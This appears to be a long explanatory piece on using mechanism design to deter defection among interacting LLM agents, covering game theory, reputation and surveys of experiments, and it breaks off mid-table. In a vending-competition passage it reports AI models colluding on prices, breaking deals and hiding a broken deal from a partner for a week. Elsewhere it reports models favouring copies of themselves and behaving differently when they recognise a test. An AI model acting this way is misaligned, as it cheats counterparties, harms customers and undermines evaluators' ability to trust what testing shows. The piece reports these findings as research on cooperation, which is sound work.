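# Mechanism design to make defection unprofitable among interacting AI agents

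## Why self-interested agents defect and what a designer can change

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that starts from a desired result and works back to the rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Economists have used it to improve trading, regulation and voting. Computer scientists who study systems of interacting programs have long argued for applying it to software agents. It can be applied much more widely with LLM agents, which are large language models that choose actions on behalf of a user or owner.

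AI agents often work for people whose interests clash. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two personal assistants that try to book the same accommodation for the same dates, each for its own user. One may give way in return for a payment, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user. Both users gain if both assistants keep the deal. But the assistant that promised the payment gains more if it withholds it once the other has withdrawn, and an assistant that expects this has little reason to withdraw. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

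### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

The best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players with two actions each. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a story about trade that has the same structure and is closer to how AI agents deal with each other. Bill and Rose each own a cap. Each prefers the other's cap but would most like to have both. Each chooses whether to hand over their own cap or keep it. If each player values their own cap at 1 and the other cap at 2, the payoffs (what each outcome is worth to each player) are as follows, with the row player's payoff first.

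| | Partner cooperates (hands over) | Partner defects (keeps) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, an experimental comparison of mechanisms for LLM agents, use the same numbers.

If the partner cooperates, the row player earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the row player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns the row player more in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, an action that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The defection gain is how much more an agent earns by defecting than by cooperating when the others cooperate, which here is 3 − 2 = 1.

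An agent's own payoffs give it enough reason to defect, so it does not have to guess its partner's move or even know its partner's payoffs. The players already have complete information about the game, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, so talking does not help. Each still has the same reason to defect, whatever the other says or intends.

The dilemma arises whenever a lone defector earns the most, followed by agents who both cooperate, agents who both defect, and a lone cooperator. The sizes of the payoffs matter to a designer who wants to change the agents' behaviour, because they determine how much a defector must stand to lose. They also determine whether mutual cooperation is the best outcome for the pair. In this example it is, because two agents that took turns exploiting each other would average 1.5 each per round, against 2 from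 steady cooperation.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is a lone defection, because the other agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since an agent that switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the agents, and in this game both prefer mutual cooperation.

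Judging results requires a separate measure. One is social welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one defects and 2 if both do. Each switch to defection raises the agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2. The Cooperative AI Foundation's online course *Cooperative Infrastructure* also presents egalitarian welfare, the payoff of the worst-off agent. Mutual cooperation ranks first on both measures, but a lone defection ranks above mutual defection on social welfare and below it on egalitarian welfare, because the agent that cooperates gets nothing.

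With more than two agents, the same conflict takes the form of free-riding. In the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, three players each hold 1 unit and choose whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed unit therefore returns only half a unit to the player who contributed it, so keeping it is the dominant strategy, with a defection gain of 0.5. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. A lone free-rider ends with 2, which is its own unit plus a third of the pot of 3, while the two contributors get 1 each. The dilemma arises whenever the multiplier is above 1, so that contributions create value, and below the number of players, so that each contributed unit returns less than 1 to its contributor.

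Retaliation is also harder to target in a group. In the two-player game, an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the partner that cheated it, but an agent that stops contributing to a shared pot hurts the free-rider and every other contributor.

### Empty threats

Most mechanisms add moves before or after the original game. These moves let agents make threats, and a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that no agent would carry out. Suppose that each player in the cap game, after seeing the other's action, may give up 1 unit of its own payoff to reduce its partner's by 2. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to cooperate and plan to punish defection, because a defector would end with 1 (3 minus the 2 lost to punishment) instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating.

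After a defection, the victim has a payoff of 0. Punishing the defector would lower it to −1 and repair nothing, so a self-interested victim would not punish, and a partner that foresees this defects. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out plans that rely on threats an agent would not carry out. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that are never reached if everyone follows the plan. A threat to answer defection with defection in later rounds can meet this requirement, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the basic game and neither agent gains by abandoning it alone.

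### What mechanism design asks of a set of rules

Leonid Hurwicz initiated mechanism design theory, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it further. The three shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. According to the prize's summary, *Mechanism design theory*, the theory provides methods for determining which rules of the game best attain a given objective. The objective may be social welfare, a seller's profit or a fair allocation.

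The classical problem in mechanism design is private information. A designer who wants to give a good to whoever values it most does not know the values, and participants may lie about them. One solution is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid then affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so bidding the true value is a dominant strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players have no private information to reveal, and the problem is that defecting gives each player a higher payoff. Work on AI agents also tends to modify an existing game, whereas classical theory often designs one from scratch. Tewolde and colleagues require that the mechanisms they study leave agents free to act as they would have in the original game and bring in no payoff from outside. Without the second restriction, a designer could get cooperation by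 offering a large enough prize.

Three terms from the classical theory apply here. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each agent does best for itself by doing what the designer wants, such as reporting a value truthfully or handing over a cap. *Voluntary participation* means no agent does worse by joining than by staying out. *Budget balance* means the payments among the agents add up to zero, so the designer neither subsidises the arrangement nor profits from it.

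A small change to the cap game gives it all three properties. Suppose a platform requires every defector to pay its partner 1.5. A lone defector and its victim then end with 1.5 each. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Cooperation now earns 2 against a cooperator, compared with 1.5 for defection, and 1.5 against a defector, compared with 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant, every payment goes from one agent to the other, and each agent gets 2 instead of 1. The last comparison assumes that the alternative to joining is mutual defection. If an agent could stay out and still deal with partners whom the rule obliges to cooperate, it would earn 3 outside, and nobody would join.

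### The condition behind every mechanism

Whatever its details, a mechanism works on a self-interested agent only if the expected loss that defection brings exceeds the defection gain. Write *g* for the defection gain, *L* for the loss and *p* for the probability that the loss actually follows. The condition is then

*p × L > g*.

In the cap game, *g* is 1, so the platform's payment of 1.5 is enough if the platform notices every defection. The payment must exceed 2 if the platform notices half of them, and 10 if it notices one in ten. In their proof for repeated play, Tewolde and colleagues similarly compare the most an agent could gain from a single defection with the cooperation it forfeits in all later rounds, weighting each round by the chance that play gets that far.

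Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. A payment charged to every defector makes cooperation dominant, but many mechanisms impose a loss only through other agents' reactions, and an agent that expects everyone to defect regardless has no cooperation to lose. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative one under all four kinds of mechanism in *CoopEval* (repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts). In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) regard equilibrium selection, the question of which equilibrium agents will reach, as important and understudied. They cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in repeated games that also had cooperative equilibria.

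A designer can attach a loss to defection in several ways. One is to change whom agents meet. If the same two agents keep dealing with each other, an agent that defects today can lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow. A designer can also change what agents see, for instance by showing each new partner an agent's record, so that a defector loses the cooperation of strangers. Payments and fines change what agents earn.

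The remaining option is to change what agents can commit to. Dafoe and colleagues show why the form of the commitment matters. If Rose binds herself to hand over her cap no matter what, Bill gets 2 for handing his over and 3 for keeping it, so he keeps it. If she binds herself to hand hers over if and only if he does, he gets 2 for handing his over and 1 for keeping it, so he hands it over. The conditional commitment lowers his payoff from defecting by 2, which is more than the 1 he would otherwise gain by defecting. Such a commitment may come from a contract, trusted hardware or a mediator, a third party that agents let decide for them according to a published rule.

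Tewolde and colleagues name three familiar devices that don't meet the condition: non-binding talk before the game, letting one player commit to a strategy first while the other watches, and a third party that recommends actions without enforcing them. None of these adds a penalty for defecting, so defection stays dominant.

### Changing the game or changing the agent

All these interventions leave the agents' goals unchanged. A fine, for example, changes only what an agent receives when it defects. A designer can instead change the agent itself, by training it to make moral decisions or prompting it to care about others. In the cap game, a prosocial agent, one that gives weight to its partner's payoff as well as its own, cooperates when that weight exceeds one half, because defecting gives it 1 more and its partner 2 less. This requires no monitoring, but a selfish partner will still defect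 and leave the prosocial agent with 0.

A company that builds both agents can train both, but a designer usually can't do this when the agents have different owners. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, describes a platform where agents from several providers trade and share resources, and where the designer has little control over the agents' goals. Such a designer cannot assume that every agent has received the same moral instruction, or that agents will still follow an instruction to sacrifice payoff under strong pressure to optimise. Recent models mostly defect when nothing in the rules discourages it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, similarly conclude that modifying agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested parties develop the agents independently.

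The problem also remains when every owner aligns its agent well. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user cancel all but one later. It would serve its user faithfully at the expense of everyone else who wants to eat out.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give a sharper example, a game in which the agents' goals are almost right. Two agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker part. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and humanity's payoff is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is that same number plus a bonus, which is 4 if it picked the lower level and 2 if the levels are equal. If both pick 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 alone gets 10, and its partner then does best by dropping to 5. The undercutting stops only when both pick 0, where each gets 2 and the service is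 worthless. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to humanity's, but quality still collapses to 0. The same game describes two agents that are each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, where the groups disagree slightly.

These arguments favour changing the rules when agents have different owners, but changing the agents can still help. Hammond and colleagues think it may be feasible to reduce dispositions such as vengefulness through training data, and prosocial agents can provably do better than selfish ones in some cases that contracts fail to cover. Changing the rules also requires someone to control the environment in which the agents meet. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that this party, if there is one, may not want to promote cooperation.

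A mechanism may also promote the wrong kind of cooperation, because social welfare as defined here counts only the agents in the game. Two firms whose pricing algorithms keep prices high are cooperating with each other. A mechanism that made it unprofitable for either to undercut the other would raise the sum of their payoffs while their customers paid higher prices.

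## How language-model agents play when the rules are left alone

Mechanism design works by changing payoffs, so it can only steer agents that respond to them. A program built to maximise a score will respond, but LLM agents may not, because they learned from human writing and their developers then trained them to be helpful. A fine for defecting is unnecessary if an agent already cooperates out of habit, and it would have no effect on an agent that ignores its payoffs.

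### Early models and reasoning models

The first experiments suggested that LLM agents cooperate by default. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that defected at different rates. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical human player, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended to forgive defections, but Llama 3 turned uncooperative unless its opponent cooperated every time. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 was even less forgiving and kept defecting after its partner defected once.

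In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) linked defection to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Their prisoner's dilemma is the cap game with every payoff multiplied by 100. Each model played it 100 times, and the table shows how many times it cooperated.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
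|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | Same model, extended thinking: 96 |

Most of these pairs compare different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado therefore also varied the reasoning of a single model, GPT-4o, in a four-player public goods game. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once, but in only 33% when it first wrote out 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by 58%. Reasoning explains only part of the difference between models, because DeepSeek-V3 defected without it and Claude cooperated with it.

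Newer models mostly defect when the game is unmodified. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the eight recent ones defected essentially every time. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, had found the same pattern of defection among recent models. Only the older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. In the models' written reasoning, Kundu and colleagues found that the agent's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while total welfare rarely came up.

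The newer models still cooperate with generous partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played repeated games, and their cooperation averaged 91 with generous partners and 18 with extortionate ones. Some models still cooperate more than people do. Studies of human players report cooperation rates of 20% to 50% in the prisoner's dilemma, while every model in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) either cooperated far more than that or did not cooperate at all.

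### Dilemmas set in stories

Deployed agents usually get a description of a situation, which may carry moral weight, instead of a payoff table. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tests whether moral context changes how models play. Its simulation, MoralSim, places repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in three business settings, where defecting means misreporting earnings to a partner despite a signed contract, violating users' privacy, or polluting.

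In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent runs one of two competing companies that train language models. Each month the agent decides whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. A lone violator wins three quarters of the new users. If both violate, watchdogs notice and the number of new users drops.

Nine models played against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. In a neutral version without a moral setting, their cooperation rates ran from 0% to 34%. The moral settings raised the rate for every model, but the rates still ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Acting morally also lowered payoffs, with GPT-4o-mini's falling from 68% to 24% of the possible range. All models behaved less morally when a low payoff could end the game for them. Most behaved best in the setting with a signed contract, even though nothing enforced it.

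In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more situations with higher stakes. They had GPT-5.1 turn entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing a rival to deploy them. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to race.

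When 15 models each played against a copy of themselves, they failed to reach the outcome with the highest social welfare in 39% of cases. This figure overstates defection because it includes games in which the players only failed to coordinate. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, both copies cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Cobben and colleagues then added numerical payoffs to the stories, which lowered the share of socially best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The defection rate in payoff-only games is therefore a poor estimate of how often the same models defect when they read about consequences for other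 people.

### What the instructions change

Models defect even without an instruction to be selfish. This matters because defection by an agent told to maximise its own points may show only that it follows instructions. Li and Shirado explain the rules in their prompts, add that everything else is uncertain, and ask for a choice without stating any goal. Backmann and colleagues also set no explicit goal, although they hint at one in a prompt that casts the agent as a chief executive.

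Such an instruction still has a large effect. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran the same game under different wordings in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units (20 per player), a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. When that probability is zero, a player who contributes loses units and helps nobody.

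The original prompt used the term "climate account" and included a statement that the group must reach the target. A neutral version removed this language. A third version added "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" to the neutral wording. The table shows the average contribution per player when there was no risk.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Selfish goal |
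|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models made contributions under the first two prompts that benefited neither themselves nor the group, so the contributions did not reflect concern for the group. The selfish goal stopped or sharply reduced these contributions in three of the four models. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split may be the obvious answer when a prompt names a target.

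Most models did not carefully maximise their own payoff when given the selfish goal. At a 10% risk, a player who contributes nothing keeps 36 units on average even if the group misses its target, while one who contributes an equal share keeps 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20, which only strong risk aversion could justify. Both mostly answered correctly when Huynh and colleagues asked them, in separate calls under the original prompt, which strategy earns more. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its contributions to the risk under the selfish goal, contributing 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

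A model's behaviour in one game is also a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 were among the models that defected almost every time in Kundu and colleagues' one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Goals also changed the behaviour of newer models. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy where an agent must earn credits to pay for its own computing. The agent chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and to another agent. In the basic version, the models were told there was no correct answer, and all three gave up some credits to benefit others, Claude Fable 5.1 most readily.

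In another version, the prompt described the situation as an evaluation that would run many times and score the model on its average credits. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 then became much less generous, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself over other agents. The other agent could not act in these choices, so they measure generosity more directly than they measure cooperation in a social dilemma.

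Evidence on prosocial instructions is thinner. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had groups of agents fish from a shared lake. They gave each agent an altruistic starting norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant. When fish stocks recovered quickly, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long a group survived, and the mix of starting norms explained 2%. When stocks recovered slowly, altruistic norms helped groups of larger models last longer, while groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting norms. The agents could revise their norms as they went, so the starting norms were a weaker treatment than a permanent instruction to care about others.

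Wording can also counteract a selfish goal. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the prompt presented each agent as a strategic player who maximises its payoff. The agents cooperated more when the prompt described the same payoffs in moral terms, and pairs earned more as well.

None of these experiments tests the same models with selfish, neutral and prosocial goals in the same game, so it remains unknown how much a prosocial instruction affects cooperation. Selfish instructions clearly make many models less cooperative, but models don't always cooperate without them.

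Selfish instructions are the realistic case for deployed agents, since someone who sends an agent to buy a flight or negotiate a contract wants a good result for themselves. A developer who hopes to train away the tendency to defect cares whether it comes from the instructions or from the agent's own disposition. The difference matters much less to a platform designer, who has to make defection unprofitable in either case.

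Owners may also come to prefer models that defect. When Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 in a repeated public goods game, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, although groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents copy the models that earn more. With only six agents, the model that contributed the least spread the most. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, these groups reached their target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. With 30 agents that met in random groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

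Agents that do not weigh payoffs are harder to design for. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round, whether or not the group still needed its share. When one Qwen agent joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group missed its target in 19 of 30 games, although the Gemini agents never missed it on their own. A fine larger than the gain from defecting would stop a free-rider that weighs payoffs, but it may have no effect on an agent that stops contributing because the game is ending.

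### How much matrix games predict

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to help. The games are too simple to generalise from, and models react to wording unrelated to the incentives. Classic games also probably appear in the training data. A model that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate through incompetence, which could falsely reassure observers. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently.

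Much of the evidence supports Tilli. Cobben and colleagues found far more defection once they removed the stories. In the collective-risk game, models' contributions look like cooperation until someone sets the risk to zero and the models still contribute, even though it is pointless. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) reports that renaming the actions is not enough to disguise a familiar game, because models seem to recognise it from its payoffs.

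It is harder to judge whether models notice they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues found signs that they did in only 0.34% of the reasoning they sampled. Perrault and Wilder found that GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its responses in the basic version. They treat such rates as a minimum, because the share reached only 46% even when the prompt said it was an evaluation.

Tilli proposes studying agents' properties separately, such as whether an agent keeps commitments when doing so leaves it worse off, or how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would first establish how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, then measure how strongly a given agent has it. They could still use simulated dilemmas to check the resulting predictions.

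Cooperation in a toy game is weak evidence that an agent will cooperate when real money is at stake. But a designer deciding whether a platform needs rules against defection only needs to know that capable agents will sometimes defect when it pays, and a simple game can show that.

Agents also break deals in richer simulations. The testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year, communicating by email. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how the models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it, a breach that would have benefited customers. According to the news site TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. In one case, Claude Opus 5 abandoned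 a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

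## Repeated play and reputation

The agents in Andon Labs' vending simulation dealt with one another for a simulated year, so a cheated agent had time to retaliate. The prospect of retaliation can make defection unprofitable even when no outside party enforces deals. This depends on how likely the agents are to meet again and how they react to what they remember.

### Grim trigger

Suppose two agents play the cap game repeatedly. After each round, another follows with probability *δ*, the continuation probability. Both agents use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever.

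If both keep cooperating, each expects 2 now, 2*δ* from the next round, 2*δ*² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − *δ*). An agent that defects earns 3 at once. Its partner then defects for ever, so the best it can do is defect too and earn 1 in each later round, for a total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

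This is the general condition on defection gains and losses, with the loss spread over time. A defector gains 1 at first, then loses 1 in every later round. On average, *δ*/(1 − *δ*) more rounds follow, which is one round when *δ* is 1/2 and four when it is 0.8. An owner who cares less about later payoffs weakens the deterrent just as a lower continuation probability would.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the threat to defect forever is credible and grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the three-player public goods game the threshold is also 1/2, because a free-rider gains 0.5 once and loses 0.5 in every later round.

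Agents do not need a long memory to make defection unprofitable. Tewolde and colleagues set the continuation probability at 0.8 and showed players only the last three rounds. Three rounds of punishment reduce a defector's expected payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, almost twice what it gained by defecting.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is one of many equilibria in a repeated game. The folk theorem shows that if play is likely enough to continue, agents can sustain almost any pattern of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself alone.

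In the cap game, an agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 per round by always keeping its cap. Suppose Bill keeps his cap every third round while Rose always hands hers over, and each threatens permanent defection if the other deviates. Bill averages 2.33 per round and Rose 1.33. Rose does better by accepting this pattern than by triggering permanent defection, so the unequal pattern is also an equilibrium. A designer who relies on repetition therefore has to steer agents away from lopsided deals as well as from permanent mutual defection.

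### Mistakes and known end dates

Grim trigger also handles mistakes badly. If one agent defects by accident, or its partner wrongly believes that it did, both permanently end up with 1 per round. An agent using tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat did particularly well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the cap game, it deters defection at the same threshold of 1/2.

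After a single mistaken defection, two agents playing tit-for-tat take turns defecting, because each retaliates for the other's last defection. Each then averages 1.5 per round instead of 2. When the continuation probability is above 1/2, the victim would do better to ignore the mistake, so the threat to retaliate is not fully credible.

*Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* notes that some generosity towards occasional mistakes improves on strict tit-for-tat. The payoffs limit how generous an agent can be. In the cap game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and its partner's cooperation raises it by 2. If the partner forgives a defection with probability *q*, defecting lowers the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by 1 − *q*. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if 2*δ*(1 − *q*) ≥ 1, where *δ* is the continuation probability.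 When *δ* is 0.8, an agent can forgive up to three in eight defections without making defection profitable for its partner.

A known end date removes the deterrent. If both agents know that round ten is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it. Both expect defection in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A designer can avoid this by making the end unpredictable.

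It is unclear whether LLM agents follow this logic. Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from 0.7 to 0.9 and found little effect. All these values are above the threshold of 1/2, so the theory does not predict a change. A better test would compare values on both sides of the threshold.

### When a longer memory reduces cooperation

A longer record of past rounds lets agents use more strategies, so in theory it should make cooperation easier to sustain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that it often has the opposite effect on language models. They had two or three copies of the same model play one of four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They prompted the agents to aim for long-term reward and told them that each round had a 99% chance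 of being followed by another.

They tested seven open-weight models in four games, for a total of 28 combinations. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 combinations, and cooperation stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. The table shows the percentage cooperation rates for some of these combinations.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
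| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

The prisoner's dilemma was the least affected game. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round once they could see at least one past round, no matter how long the record was. A designer who tested agents only on this game could easily miss the problem.

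Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulating retaliation. A stray defection provokes another, and agents with a long history keep seeing both for many rounds. An agent that sees only two rounds soon forgets them, which has the same effect as forgiving. In mixed pairs playing the trust game, a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw 80 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner, which saw two.

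To test whether a longer visible history was enough by itself to reduce cooperation, one experiment kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested this way, so the content of the history matters more than its length. This does not prove that the models misread their histories, since any agent that rewards cooperation should cooperate more when the record shows more of it.

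Runs in which the models answered without reasoning first give stronger evidence of a reasoning problem, because cooperation generally declined less in those runs. In the game with the largest gap, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds visible cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Its written reasoning could have caused this without being irrational, but the result was bad for both copies.

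Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate unconditionally. If so, a defector could exploit it without facing the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in repeated play.

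### Image scoring

Retaliation by the victim does little to deter defection when agents rarely meet the same partner twice, as on a large trading platform, so the punishment has to come from other agents. Economists and biologists call this indirect reciprocity. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that it relies on the group's memory, while direct reciprocity between the same two agents relies on an agent's own memory.

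Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built a simple model of indirect reciprocity. In each encounter, one player can give another a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. In the cap game, both players make this choice at the same time, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. In the model, every player starts with a score of 0, gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing. A player's strategy is the lowest score another player can have and still receive its help.

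In the simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 encounters each per generation, so the same two players almost never met again. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring. After 166 generations, everyone used the same strategy of helping anyone with a score of 0 or more. The benefit of helping was ten times the cost, a much easier case for cooperation than the cap game.

Cooperation requires that the chance of knowing a partner's score exceed *c*/*b*, so agents in the cap game must know the record of more than half the partners they meet. This again compares gain with expected loss, because refusing to help saves 1 now and risks losing help worth 2 later, but only if the next partner knows about the refusal.

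The cooperation did not last once Nowak and Sigmund added random changes of strategy. While there are no defectors, players who help everyone do as well as those who check scores, so their numbers can drift upwards. Defectors then return to exploit them, and players who check scores drive the defectors out again. Cooperation was more robust when defectors tried to invade more often, because this kept down the number of players who help everyone.

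### Telling punishment from defection

A more serious flaw in image scoring is that an agent loses a point for refusing to help a known defector, just as it would for cheating an honest partner. A self-interested agent would therefore rather help the defector to protect its own score. This makes it a second-order free-rider, an agent that cooperates but leaves punishing defectors to others.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, give conditions under which agents have an interest in helping good partners and refusing bad ones, when everyone is publicly either good or bad. Under the simplest norms, a good reputation is worth *b* more than a bad one in the long run. Helping a good partner has a cost *c* and earns a good reputation, so it is in the agent's interest if *b* > *c*. But if reputation depends only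 on the agent's own action, helping a bad partner earns the same reputation at the same cost, so refusing is in the agent's interest only if *b* < *c*. Both conditions cannot hold, so self-interested agents who help good partners will not punish bad ones by refusing to help them.

Mistakes make the problem worse. If one agent defects by accident, its next partner punishes it and gets a bad record for doing so. A third agent then punishes that partner, and the punishments keep spreading. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* traces this objection to work by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd, which showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when agents make errors.

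The remedy is to record both the refusal and whom the agent refused. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* compares four common norms, or rules for judging behaviour. Under all four, helping a good partner earns an agent a good reputation, and refusing one earns it a bad reputation. The norms differ in how helping or refusing a bad partner affects an agent's reputation.

| Norm | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
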